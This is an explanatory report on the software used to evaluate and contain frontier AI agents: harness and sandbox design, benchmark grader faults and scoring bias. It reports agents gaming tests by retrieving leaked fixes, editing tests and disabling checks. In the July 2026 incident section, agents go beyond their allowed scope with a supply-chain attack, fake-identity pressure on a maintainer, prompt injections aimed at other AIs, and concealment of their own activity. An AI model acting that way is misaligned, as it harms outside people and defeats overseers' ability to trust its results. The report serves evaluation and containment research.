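# Software reliability of the infrastructure used to evaluate and contain frontier AI models

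## What evaluation and containment software does

Evaluation infrastructure is the software that developers and outside testers use to measure what a frontier AI model can do and to confine the model during testing. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Testers increasingly run these models as agents. An agent is a model run in a loop with tools so that it can take many actions towards a task, such as running a command, reading the output, editing a file and trying again. Testing an agent requires an evaluation harness, which is the software that sets up the tasks, runs the agent, calls the grader and records the result. It also requires a sandbox, which is the isolated computing environment where the agent's actions take effect. Both are ordinary software, and their default settings, configuration files and bugs can all spoil a test.

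The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, maintains a widely used harness called Inspect, whose code has been public since May 2024. An Inspect evaluation has three main components, according to the framework's introductory page, *Inspect*. A dataset holds the samples, each with an input (the prompt) and a target (the correct answer or guidance for grading). Solvers turn the input into a result. The simplest solver calls the model once, and a more elaborate one runs an agent. Scorers, Inspect's word for graders, are the code, tests or models that determine whether a run succeeded.

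### One run from start to finish

A capture-the-flag task is a security exercise in which the agent must break into a practice system to find a hidden string, the flag. In Inspect, the sample for such a task could contain a prompt describing the exercise, the flag as the target, and a list of files to put in place.

The harness loads the sample and builds the sandbox. UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, the manual page on this part of Inspect, describes the sequence. Inspect starts the machines listed in a configuration file (here, perhaps one for the agent and one for the victim), copies in the sample's files, including the flag, and then runs a setup script. Every sample gets its own sandbox so that one run cannot disturb another. This step can affect reproducibility because the default sandbox starts from a public software image that its publisher sometimes updates under the same name. Two teams that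 run the same evaluation months apart may therefore use different software unless they pin an exact version.

Next the harness sends the prompt to the model, which usually runs on its developer's servers and answers over an API, an interface for other programs. The reply may contain a tool call, which is a structured request, for example to run a shell command. The harness carries out the request. In Inspect, the tool's own code runs in the harness's process, outside the sandbox. Only the work that the tool passes through a dedicated interface runs inside the sandbox, and the output returns through the same interface. The harness adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again, and the loop repeats.

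Separating the harness from the sandbox has a security purpose. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect sits outside the sandbox and sends commands in, so everything that happens inside begins with a command from outside. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, built its Hawk platform on Inspect and uses this separation to protect credentials. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* says that in Hawk the trusted process outside makes every call to the model, and the sandbox holds no model key. The harness still has to read whatever the sandbox returns, and UK AISI warns that an agent could in future use this channel to attack Inspect's own code.

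The loop ends when the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit the testers have set, such as a time limit or a maximum number of messages. The harness then calls the grader. For a capture-the-flag task, a text comparison may be enough to check whether the agent has the right string. Other tasks need judgement. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that nine government participants ran together, part of which concerned fraud and leaks of sensitive information. For that part, two models and a group of human annotators graded each run using the task prompt, every tool call and the final output. The annotators could mark a run "NA" if a technical failure made it impossible to tell whether the agent would have behaved safely.

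The harness also stores the transcript, the record of the agent's messages, reasoning and actions in one run, and removes the sandbox. Last, it combines the runs into a score. This looks like trivial arithmetic, but it involves a choice about broken runs. Seah and colleagues define the pass rate as

pass rate = (tasks that human annotators marked "pass") / (all tasks).

Suppose that 100 tasks yield 80 passes, 10 fails and 10 runs marked NA because of technical failures. The exercise's formula includes NA runs in the denominator, so the pass rate is 80%, and the technical failures make the model look less safe. Excluding the NA runs would give 80/90, or about 89%. The exercise did exclude them when calculating how often human and model graders disagreed. Either convention is defensible, but a reader who sees only the headline percentage cannot tell which one the testers used or how many runs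 broke.

### What confines the agent

UK AISI sorts isolation along three axes: tooling, host and network.

Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model has and whether it can execute code. In the strictest form, tool calls have no real effects. The joint exercise, for example, used synthetic tools that imitated actions such as sending money without performing them. Seah and colleagues accepted some loss of realism to avoid unplanned effects on the world.

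Host isolation keeps the agent from taking over the computer on which the sandbox runs. The most common tool is the container, which gives a program its own files and processes. It shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host machine and every other container on it. Sharing the kernel makes containers fast and light on computing resources, but code that takes over a kernel controls everything running on it, as METR's *Isolation Levels* notes. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel, so an agent that takes over that kernel still faces another barrier. Inspect supports both, and UK AISI offers container plug-ins for everyday use and one based on virtual machines for high-risk evaluations.

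METR's platform offers stronger isolation than an ordinary container, but none of the hardened options can give a task access to a GPU, the type of chip that AI models run on. Tasks that need a GPU therefore run in an ordinary container, and METR advises operators to compensate by monitoring them more closely, cutting off internet access or requiring human approval of actions.

Network isolation controls outbound access, meaning any path from inside the sandbox to a system outside it. Sandboxes usually start with no outbound access. METR's sandboxes begin without internet access, as does the sandbox that Inspect generates when a test includes no configuration. Many tasks require some access, however. An agent with a programming task, for example, may need to install software packages from public registries. One solution is a package mirror, an internal server that supplies the packages so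 that the sandbox need not contact the public internet. Another is to allow access to a few named hosts, but each allowed host is still a path out of the sandbox. METR points out that its strictest network settings do not stop an agent from uploading data to an allowed package registry.

Security tests require more from the network rules than most tests do. A cyber range, which is a simulated network built for security exercises, has several machines that must be able to reach one another. In most designs, the rules must also block those machines from reaching anything else.

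Some traffic is exempt from these rules by design. Inspect's "no network" setting applies to processes in the container, so a web-search tool that runs outside it still works. Some model developers also run search or code execution for the model on their own servers. The sandbox's rules do not apply to those tools either, and METR tells its users to treat enabling one as granting network access.

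### Tests without production safeguards

Developers release their models with production safeguards, which are filters and monitors that block activities such as writing malware. Testers of dangerous capabilities often switch these safeguards off, because otherwise a failed attack could mean either that the model lacked the skill or that a filter blocked the attempt. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls this practice standard for cybersecurity evaluations. UK AISI followed it when testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, because it wanted to measure what the model would attempt without intervention. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that a second model simulated the whole environment in place of real systems.

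Switching off the safeguards does not remove the model's own safety training, so a model running without filters can still decline to do something harmful. Developers sometimes test "helpful-only" versions that lack this training too. After an incident in its own tests, UK AISI concluded in its *Incident Report* (2026) that containment should not depend on the model choosing to respect its limits.

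Without the filters, containment rests on the test environment. Anthropic wrote in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that testing without safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained." A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company conceded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several. It explained that cyber evaluations are hard to contain with any single layer because they favour agents that probe their surroundings and work around obstacles, and because testers run them many thousands of times. Anthropic's July 2026 review covered 141,006 runs. A gap that an agent finds once in ten thousand runs would turn up about fourteen times in a set of that size.

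### Wrong scores and wrong boundaries

Evaluation software can fail to measure a model correctly or fail to contain it. When measurement fails, the score does not reflect what the model can do. For example, according to Inspect's manual, the sandbox caps a command's output at 10 megabytes by default. If a command produces more, the built-in sandboxes discard the beginning of the output and report that the command succeeded. An agent that needed a line from the discarded part may then fail the task, and the log will show this as the model's failure. Measurement errors can also inflate a score, as when a faulty grader accepts a wrong answer.

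In the second case, the operators are wrong about where the boundary is. Inspect is again an example, and UK AISI warns users about the problem. The configuration that Inspect generates automatically cuts off the network. If a test's author supplies a custom file, perhaps only to give the sandbox more memory, it replaces the entire generated file, including the line that cuts off the network. Docker Compose, the underlying container software, allows outbound internet access by default, so an author who forgets to restore that line connects the sandbox to the internet without seeing an error message. The evaluation runs normally, and even the score may be right unless the agent uses the connection to look up the answer.

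A misconfiguration is a setting that differs from what the operators intended, and it requires no flaw in the software. In a sandbox escape, an agent exploits a flaw to cross a closed boundary. Operators can find a misconfiguration by checking the settings and trying the forbidden connections before the run starts. An escape can happen even when every setting is correct, so the defences against it are security updates, stronger isolation and supervised attempts to break out. The difference also affects what one can infer about the model, because an agent that exploits a flaw has overcome a barrier, while one that uses an open path may have seen no sign that a barrier was supposed to exist.

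In incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to leave their test environment, and Anthropic's models reached the internet over a path that a misconfiguration had left open. Anthropic considers its own case closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, though it grants that the distinction is not perfectly sharp. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that interpretation. UK AISI's incident involved neither a vulnerability nor a misconfiguration. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, and the agents then used it against real people and organisations. Checking the sandbox's settings against the operators' intentions would not have caught the problem, because the settings were as intended and the operators had misjudged what an agent would do within them.

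### Who builds the parts and who relies on the results

A single evaluation run can use code written by several groups. Developers run their own evaluations and also hire contractors. Anthropic uses outside partners, including the security company Irregular, to create test environments and help run them. Government institutes write software as well as use it, and UK AISI has helped its US counterpart, as well as METR and the research organisation Apollo Research, adopt its sandboxing tools. Volunteers also contribute to Inspect, which had more than 240 contributors by June 2026, and a companion collection offered over 200 ready-made evaluations, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists plug-ins from groups such as Meridian and Redwood Research. All of this code depends on general-purpose software such as Docker, which was not designed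 with adversarial AI agents in mind.

Sharing code spares each team from writing its own harness and gives more users a chance to notice faults, but a single fault can then affect many evaluations at once. The code that connects the shared parts gets less scrutiny. UK AISI describes much of the supporting infrastructure as "invisible, rarely documented, and developed from scratch" by each team that attempts serious evaluation. Safeguards can also be missed when responsibility is divided between parties. For example, Inspect checks that Docker is recent enough to have the features it needs, but leaves users to install Docker's security updates. Anthropic traced the open path in its own incidents to a misunderstanding with its contractor about internet access.

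Developers use evaluation results to design safeguards and to judge whether they can release a model safely. Governments use them to assess national security risks, which is one reason UK AISI gives for having state bodies run their own evaluations. Underestimating a model's capabilities can lead a developer to release it with weak safeguards, while overestimating them can delay a harmless model or lead to needless restrictions on it. A containment failure harms outsiders first, but it also interrupts testing. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the summer's incidents. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute halted its highest-risk cyber evaluations and could resume most of its evaluation activity only around the start of October.

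## Harness and grader faults that distort scores

A score can go wrong while the harness builds the environment, while the agent works, when the grader judges the result, or when the harness adds up the runs. Most of the documented cases come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with their own graders that many teams run on many models. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for trusting a benchmark score. Task validity means an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the skill the testers want to measure. Outcome validity means the grader reports success if and only if the agent has completed the task.

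Zhu and colleagues turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Some items cover the environment, such as clearing leftovers from the previous task, preventing the agent from accessing the answers, and freezing the setup at release. Others cover particular kinds of grader or honest reporting. When they applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Some faults raised scores and others lowered them, so readers cannot correct for them by adjusting every published score in the same direction.

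### Answers within the agent's reach

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built a tool that uses language models to search its old transcripts for cheating, and people then checked the successful cases. One benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. CAISI reported that agents had found one flag in a configuration file that the testers had accidentally left readable. In other runs, agents found walkthroughs from the original competitions online.

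SWE-bench Verified had a similar weakness. In each of its 500 tasks, a model must fix a real bug in an open-source Python library, and newer versions of the library contain the fix. CAISI had left internet access on so that agents could install packages, and OpenAI's o3 used it to read the newer code.

Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in December 2025, found that models succeeded by such routes in at least 0.3% of Cybench runs and at least 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified runs. Cursor, which makes a coding tool of the same name, found far more cases in 2026 on SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark with longer tasks. In 63% of the successful runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. After Cursor sealed the git history (a project's record of changes, which can include later ones) and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from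 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Cutting off the internet also removes legitimate help, so the drop in score doesn't measure cheating alone. If 63% of Opus's successes were look-ups, they made up about 55 of its 87.1 points, yet its score fell by only 14. Opus could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking them up.

Some benchmark leaks are harder to spot than a stray file. KernelBench, which tests whether models can write code for GPUs, left correct answers in GPU memory, where an agent's program could read them. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that the official code for τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, included actual test tasks in the worked examples it supplied to one ready-made agent. The researchers had already paid for the runs and had to discard that agent's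 results.

CAISI's repairs were mostly simple. According to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, it now runs coding evaluations fully offline and limits agents' internet access in cyber evaluations to package installation and a few named domains. It also advises testers to delete files and git histories that reveal solutions. During this work, CAISI learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that they had been running SWE-bench Verified without internet access, a setting the benchmark's documentation did not specify. Earlier comparisons between their scores and CAISI's would therefore have mixed results from different test conditions.

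### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to repair the original SWE-bench. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed fair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, which covered 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found that 59.4% had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix did not need. One test, for example, imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not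 specify.

The 59.4% is a share of the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because a strong model struggled with them. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The audit did not cover the benchmark's other 362 problems. If all 82 were impossible, a model could score at most about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

Some models still passed tasks of this kind because they had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, it drew on the library's release notes in its reasoning to identify a parameter that the hidden tests required but the problem statement did not. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix, or specific details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. The published scores therefore combined the effects of strict tests, which lowered them, and memorised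 answers, which raised them. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, while software engineers, with five reviewing each task, put the number at 249. Many of the broken tasks had overly strict tests or incomplete prompts. Others had misleading prompts, or tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The best models had reached 80.3% on the benchmark. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of that score came from broken ones.

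Terminal-Bench is a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out at a command line. Version 2.0 went through human review and attempts to cheat its tests before release, yet within months users had filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, repaired 28 tasks for version 2.1. In 16 of them, the instructions and the tests disagreed. One task, for example, required the agent to leave a database file byte-for-byte unchanged, but its instructions omitted this requirement. When the same agents were tested again after the repairs, pass rates on five tasks rose from at most 15% to more than 50%. Agents had often been producing valid solutions that the old tests rejected.

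Evaluators can repair such a mismatch by changing either the instructions or the test, but the resulting tasks differ. The developer Z.ai, which had published an earlier corrected version of Terminal-Bench, usually added the hidden requirement to the instructions. Buchanan and colleagues more often loosened the test, because stating what the grader expects gives away part of the solution.

A test can also start rejecting correct work long after release. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer, and its grader looked for particular elements on live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the browser section, lowering one leading open-source agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points. Twelve of the 28 faulty Terminal-Bench tasks had also broken because something they depended on had changed, such as the version of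 a software package. Buchanan and colleagues removed the outside dependency where they could and otherwise fixed its version. They also rerun a known correct solution, which fails if such a change has broken the task.

### Graders that accept empty or wrong work

An agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline section of τ-bench, while a GPT-4o agent that tried to help customers scored 35%. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the right response is to leave the booking system unchanged. The grader checks only that nothing changed. Zhu and colleagues recommend in their checklist that success conditions be too complex to satisfy by accident and that baseline scores be reported alongside the results.

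Zhu and colleagues found similar gaps elsewhere. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, used a language model to grade some questions, and the model accepted an empty reply where the expected answer was "N/A". This and other flaws inflated scores by 1.4 to 5.2 points. KernelBench varied the numbers it fed to the agent's code but never the shape or memory layout of the data, so code that worked in only one configuration could pass. This overstated the rate of correct programs by about 31 points. SWE-Lancer, a software benchmark, kept its tests where an agent could overwrite them and score 100% without doing the work, though Zhu and colleagues did not report that any published score came from this flaw.

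In CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, an agent must exploit a known software vulnerability to produce some effect on a server, such as making it unresponsive. The grader checked only for the effect, so several models passed by overwhelming the server with traffic. CAISI found that at least 4.8% of runs succeeded by unintended means like this. It also found that o4-mini passed one SWE-bench Verified task by disabling the check that was failing. Several models tried to edit the tests, but this had no effect because the harness restores the original test files before grading, a protection that SWE-Lancer lacked.

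CVE-Bench's graders have since become stricter. For one type of database attack, the old grader gave credit if a certain command appeared in the server's log, even if the command had not run. This inflated performance by 32.5 points, according to Zhu and colleagues. In another group of tasks, the agent had to make a vulnerable application contact a forbidden server, but the grader also gave credit when the agent contacted the server directly. After the server was restricted to traffic from the application, success rates fell by up to 10%, *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports. CAISI added a rule to its own prompt saying that a generic attack on the server counts as a failure.

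Repairs that remove undeserved passes can make a benchmark look harder. In one Terminal-Bench task, a faulty build had left the grader with no correct answer to compare against, and the grader passed outputs it should have rejected. The average pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair.

### Parsing errors

A grader has to extract the answer from a model's output before scoring it. Zhu and colleagues note that graders often rely on unstated assumptions about format, for example that the answer begins with "Answer:". They cite Kydlíček and Gandenberger, who found that such assumptions lowered measured performance by 5.3%. Stating the required format in the task fixes this, because a model that then ignores the format has made a real mistake.

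Stating the answer format does not help if the benchmark and the agent software give conflicting instructions. AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, tells agents to return an empty answer when they cannot find the information. The agent software that Kapoor and colleagues ran on it told the model to return an answer anyway and set a separate marker to "false". Models sometimes wrote an explanation for abstaining, which the grader marked as a wrong answer.

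A single bug in shared grading code can affect many tasks. Buchanan and colleagues tried their auditing method on 34 tasks from Harbor-Index, a collection that draws on 29 benchmarks. Manual review found two bugs in shared graders that affected 13 tasks. One grader mishandled special characters, and another ran the agent's program twice. The Harbor-Index team then did more rounds of review and repair.

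### Time and memory limits

Terminal-Bench task creators set time, memory and processor limits based on what they themselves had used. Some limits were so tight that the reference solution hit them. Buchanan and colleagues raised these to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grader needed, a minimum they call a feasibility floor.

A time limit can affect scores even when the tasks can be finished within it. More than half of the failed runs on the repaired benchmark ended because time ran out. The share varied by agent software, from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI to 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code, though each ran different models. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's own agent software, Codex, than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard agent. Much of the difference was in speed rather than ability. When the researchers extended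 the limit to 32 times the original, the gap closed, and the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5.

Measured run times can also include delays unrelated to the agent. Kapoor and colleagues warn that their own timings may include waits caused by the model provider's rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can send.

Laboratories do not all use the same resource limits. According to Buchanan and colleagues, Anthropic reported a Terminal-Bench 2.0 score for Claude Opus 4.6 with a resource ceiling of three times the guaranteed allocation. They also cite a 2026 Anthropic study as evidence that infrastructure configuration alone can shift agentic coding scores. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 52.4% to 57.9% when Z.ai changed only the environment, with fixes such as installing a system package whose absence crashed the agent and stopping one task from running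 out of memory. A five-point gap between models from different laboratories could therefore come from differences in the test environment. Raising the minimum resources does not settle what the right limit is, so Buchanan and colleagues recommend treating the resource budget as part of the measurement and testing how much the score depends on it.

### Telling the model's failures from the environment's

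Most of these faults look the same as genuine failures in the results file, so finding them requires reading the transcripts. Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000, and used language models to examine 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser, an unavailable file or a missing code library. The obstacles did not necessarily cause these failures, since agents often recover from errors and would have failed some of the tasks anyway, but they leave a large share of the recorded failures ambiguous.

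The UK AI Security Institute has examined 6,390 transcripts from its own tests for quality issues such as refusals and faults in tool use. CAISI contributed to a joint paper with the institute on how to do this work, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) includes a check that needs no AI, a text search for "command not found" messages, which shows when an agent tried to use a program that the sandbox did not have. Finding subtler faults takes a model that reads the transcripts, and CAISI found that its reviewing models became much more reliable on capture-the-flag tasks once it gave them the intended solution.

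Grading errors are invisible if the transcript stops at the agent's answer. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) therefore recommends storing what the grader received, the criteria it applied and the decision it made.

### What to do with crashed runs

Crashes are easier to recognise than faulty tests, but recent benchmarks count them differently. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) repeats any run interrupted by an infrastructure error, using the same configuration, and does this for every condition it compares. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) excludes runs stopped by an external failure but still scores those in which the agent itself used up the memory. This distinction is sensible if the memory limit is fair, but the limit was unfair for some Terminal-Bench tasks.

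The choice can affect a large part of the data. Buchanan and colleagues removed roughly 27% of the Terminal-Bench runs they had collected, because of infrastructure errors, before analysing why agents fail. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that infrastructure problems led OpenAI to evaluate o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. In *RSIBench-Infra* (2026), a test of whether agents can speed up AI training and inference, Claude has scores for only 10 of 20 tasks. On the other 10, its provider's interface stopped the run with a message about a possible breach of safety policy. Claude's averages therefore cover only half the tasks included in the averages of a model that completed all 20.

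A worked example shows how much the rule matters. Suppose that a model truly solves 50% of tasks, and that 6% of runs crash at random and count as failures. The expected score is

0.50 × (1 − 0.06) = 0.47, or 47%.

The standard error, which measures how far a score typically is from its expected value by chance, is √(0.47 × 0.53 / n) for n independent runs. It falls from about 2.2 points with 500 runs to about 1.1 with 2,000, but the 3-point bias stays the same. With 500 runs, the usual 95% interval around a score of 47% is about 43% to 51%, which includes the true value. With 2,000 runs, the interval is about 45% to 49%, which excludes it.

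Chance variation on real benchmarks is about as large. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which attempt they used. Averaging several attempts reduces this noise but does not remove the bias from crashes, which also differs between models. A random 6% crash rate lowers the score of a model that solves 90% of tasks by 5.4 points, but lowers the score of one that solves 10% by only 0.6.

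Discarding the crashed runs would fix the example above, since 0.47 / 0.94 = 0.50. But this works only if crashes are unrelated to difficulty. Hard tasks tend to take longer and use more memory, which gives them more opportunity to crash. Suppose that half the tasks are easy and half are hard, with the same overall crash rate of 6%:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 80% | 20% | 50% |
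| Crash rate | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| Score if crashes count as failures | 78.4% | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| Score if crashes are discarded | 80% | 20% | 51.3% |

Out of 1,000 runs, 490 easy ones and 450 hard ones finish without crashing. Easy tasks now make up 52% of the sample, so the score rises slightly above the true 50%. In general, the upward bias equals −Cov(p, c) / (1 − c̄), where p is a task's success rate, c is its crash rate, and c̄ is the average crash rate. The covariance, Cov(p, c), is negative when harder tasks crash more. If the overall crash rate were 27%, as in the Terminal-Bench data, and hard tasks still crashed five times as often as easy ones, the score would be 57.4%.

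Repeating crashed runs until each task has the same number of completed attempts restores the balance between easy and hard tasks. This fails when a task crashes every time, or when attempts that would have succeeded are more likely to crash, perhaps because they run longer. It is safer to report two bounds, one counting every crash as a failure and the other counting every crash as a success. In the original example the bounds are 47% and 53%, and apart from sampling error, the true success rate lies between them whatever caused the crashes. For Claude on *RSIBench-Infra*, with half the tasks missing, similar bounds on the share of tasks solved would be 50 points apart.

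### Near a capability threshold

An error of three points rarely matters when a model's score is far from the threshold for a decision. But suppose a developer has committed to stronger safeguards once a model can solve 48% of a set of dangerous tasks. The model in the example can solve 50%, so it should trigger them. If no runs crash, the chance that it scores below 48% anyway is about 19% with 500 runs and 4% with 2,000. If 6% of runs crash and count as failures, that chance is 67% with 500 runs and 81% with 2,000. More runs make the wrong decision more likely because the measured score converges on 47%, which is below the threshold.

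Discarding crashes can cause the opposite mistake. If the hardest tasks drop out of the sample, a model that truly solves 47% of tasks could score above 48%, and the developer would restrict it unnecessarily.

Benchmark faults have the same effect, often on a larger scale. Across 19 agents, the repairs to Terminal-Bench moved individual scores by up to 12 points, although the ranking hardly changed (the rank correlation between versions was 0.958). The faulty version was therefore reliable enough for most comparisons between models, but not for checking a model against a fixed threshold, which depends on the absolute score. OpenAI has used SWE-bench Verified in this kind of work, to track and forecast coding progress under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities.

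When a score is close to a threshold, it is better to fix faults in the setup before adding more runs. In the example, 30 of the first 500 runs crashed. Reading those 30 transcripts and repairing the cause would improve the decision more than paying for another 1,500 runs on the same faulty setup.

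## Tasks that cannot be completed as intended

A target machine that never started, a missing file or a wrong line in the prompt can lower an agent's score, as faults did in SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. In a cyber evaluation, the same defects can also push the agent towards systems outside the test. An agent that gets no response from its target cannot easily tell whether the machine is well defended or switched off, so it may assume this is part of the challenge and try something else. Testers usually want this persistence, which is part of what they are measuring. But once the agent has tried every route they planned, it has only unplanned ones left, and some of those lead to other people's computers if the sandbox has outbound access.

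A defect also makes runs longer. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a 0.1% chance at each step of trying something outside the task's scope. If it finishes in 20 steps, the chance that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%. If a defect blocks it and it continues to a limit of 500 steps, the chance is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. The per-step chance probably rises during a real run, since agents tend to try the obvious routes first. UK AISI found in work with Irregular that evaluators need large token budgets (allowances of text for the model to read and write) to see what recent models can do in cyber tasks, but those budgets also give a blocked agent more time to try routes outside the task's scope.

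On 21 July 2026, UK AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A week later, the institute found a much more serious case.

### The July 2026 incident

UK AISI compared a new cyber range with an existing one by testing seven models on them in 122 runs. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on and production safeguards off, which it calls common practice in frontier evaluations. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the scope of the test. Nine of those runs involved Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

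| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of the actions were part of a sustained supply-chain attack attempted by a single Mythos 5 agent, which tried to reach a target by tampering with software that other people rely on. The agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. It sent real people messages and files intended to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. It also used prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant for other AI systems. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

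One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these. Each run had its own sandbox, but agents could pass material between runs through the open internet, so the runs were not independent. The rate of 9 in 43 (21%) for Mythos 5 may therefore overstate how often the model would start such behaviour by itself. The shared material also compromised the capability measurement, because some later agents had help that earlier ones did not.

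The most serious attempts failed, and UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. The institute's general security monitoring detected the activity on 28 July. UK AISI acknowledged that in several cases human vigilance only narrowly prevented harm. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack the institute's own systems, but none needed to because they already had internet access.

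### How much the faulty prompt explains

In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to wrongly conclude that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. UK AISI sees good reason to believe that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more "creative" and more transgressive methods.

The faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because some agents took unsanctioned actions even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. Its contribution is hard to estimate because UK AISI's public summary does not give separate rates of unsanctioned actions under the faulty and correct prompts. Other conditions also made the behaviour possible, and repairing the prompt alone would not have changed them. The task was hard even with a correct prompt, the agents had open internet access, and the prompt did not forbid using the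 internet against outsiders or manipulating people.

### Replaying the attack

It is also unclear how far the agent understood that its targets were real. The institute's technical report, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, leaves this open, describing activity directed at "what were, in practice, real people and organisations". During the run, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". If it reasonably believed they were not real, clearer information might have prevented the attack.

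Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) by replaying the run from just before the agent submitted its malicious code. In a long run, the software around a model periodically replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary, a process called compaction. The researchers edited the summary in this run to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the evaluation and that the agent was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the scope of the evaluation. A simulator without internet access produced all the tool results, so nothing the model did could reach anyone.

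After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when the researchers let it resume the task, it kept attacking in every sample they observed, even with all 16 edits in place.

The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples, or 12%. With so few samples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 31%. The ban clearly had a large effect, but at a rate of 12%, ten runs that reached this point would have a 72% chance of producing at least one attack.

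A ban may work better in normal use than it did here. Järviniemi and colleagues note that testers would often put scope instructions in the system prompt or the user's message rather than in a compaction summary. The replay also began after the agent had started an attack, and an instruction at the start of the run might have kept it from forming the plan.

Other models also behaved as Mythos 5 did. Six of the seven models in the comparison often carried out attacks that they said, when asked, would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The researchers think this may be partly because its reasoning showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test, so this result is weaker evidence of how it would act elsewhere.

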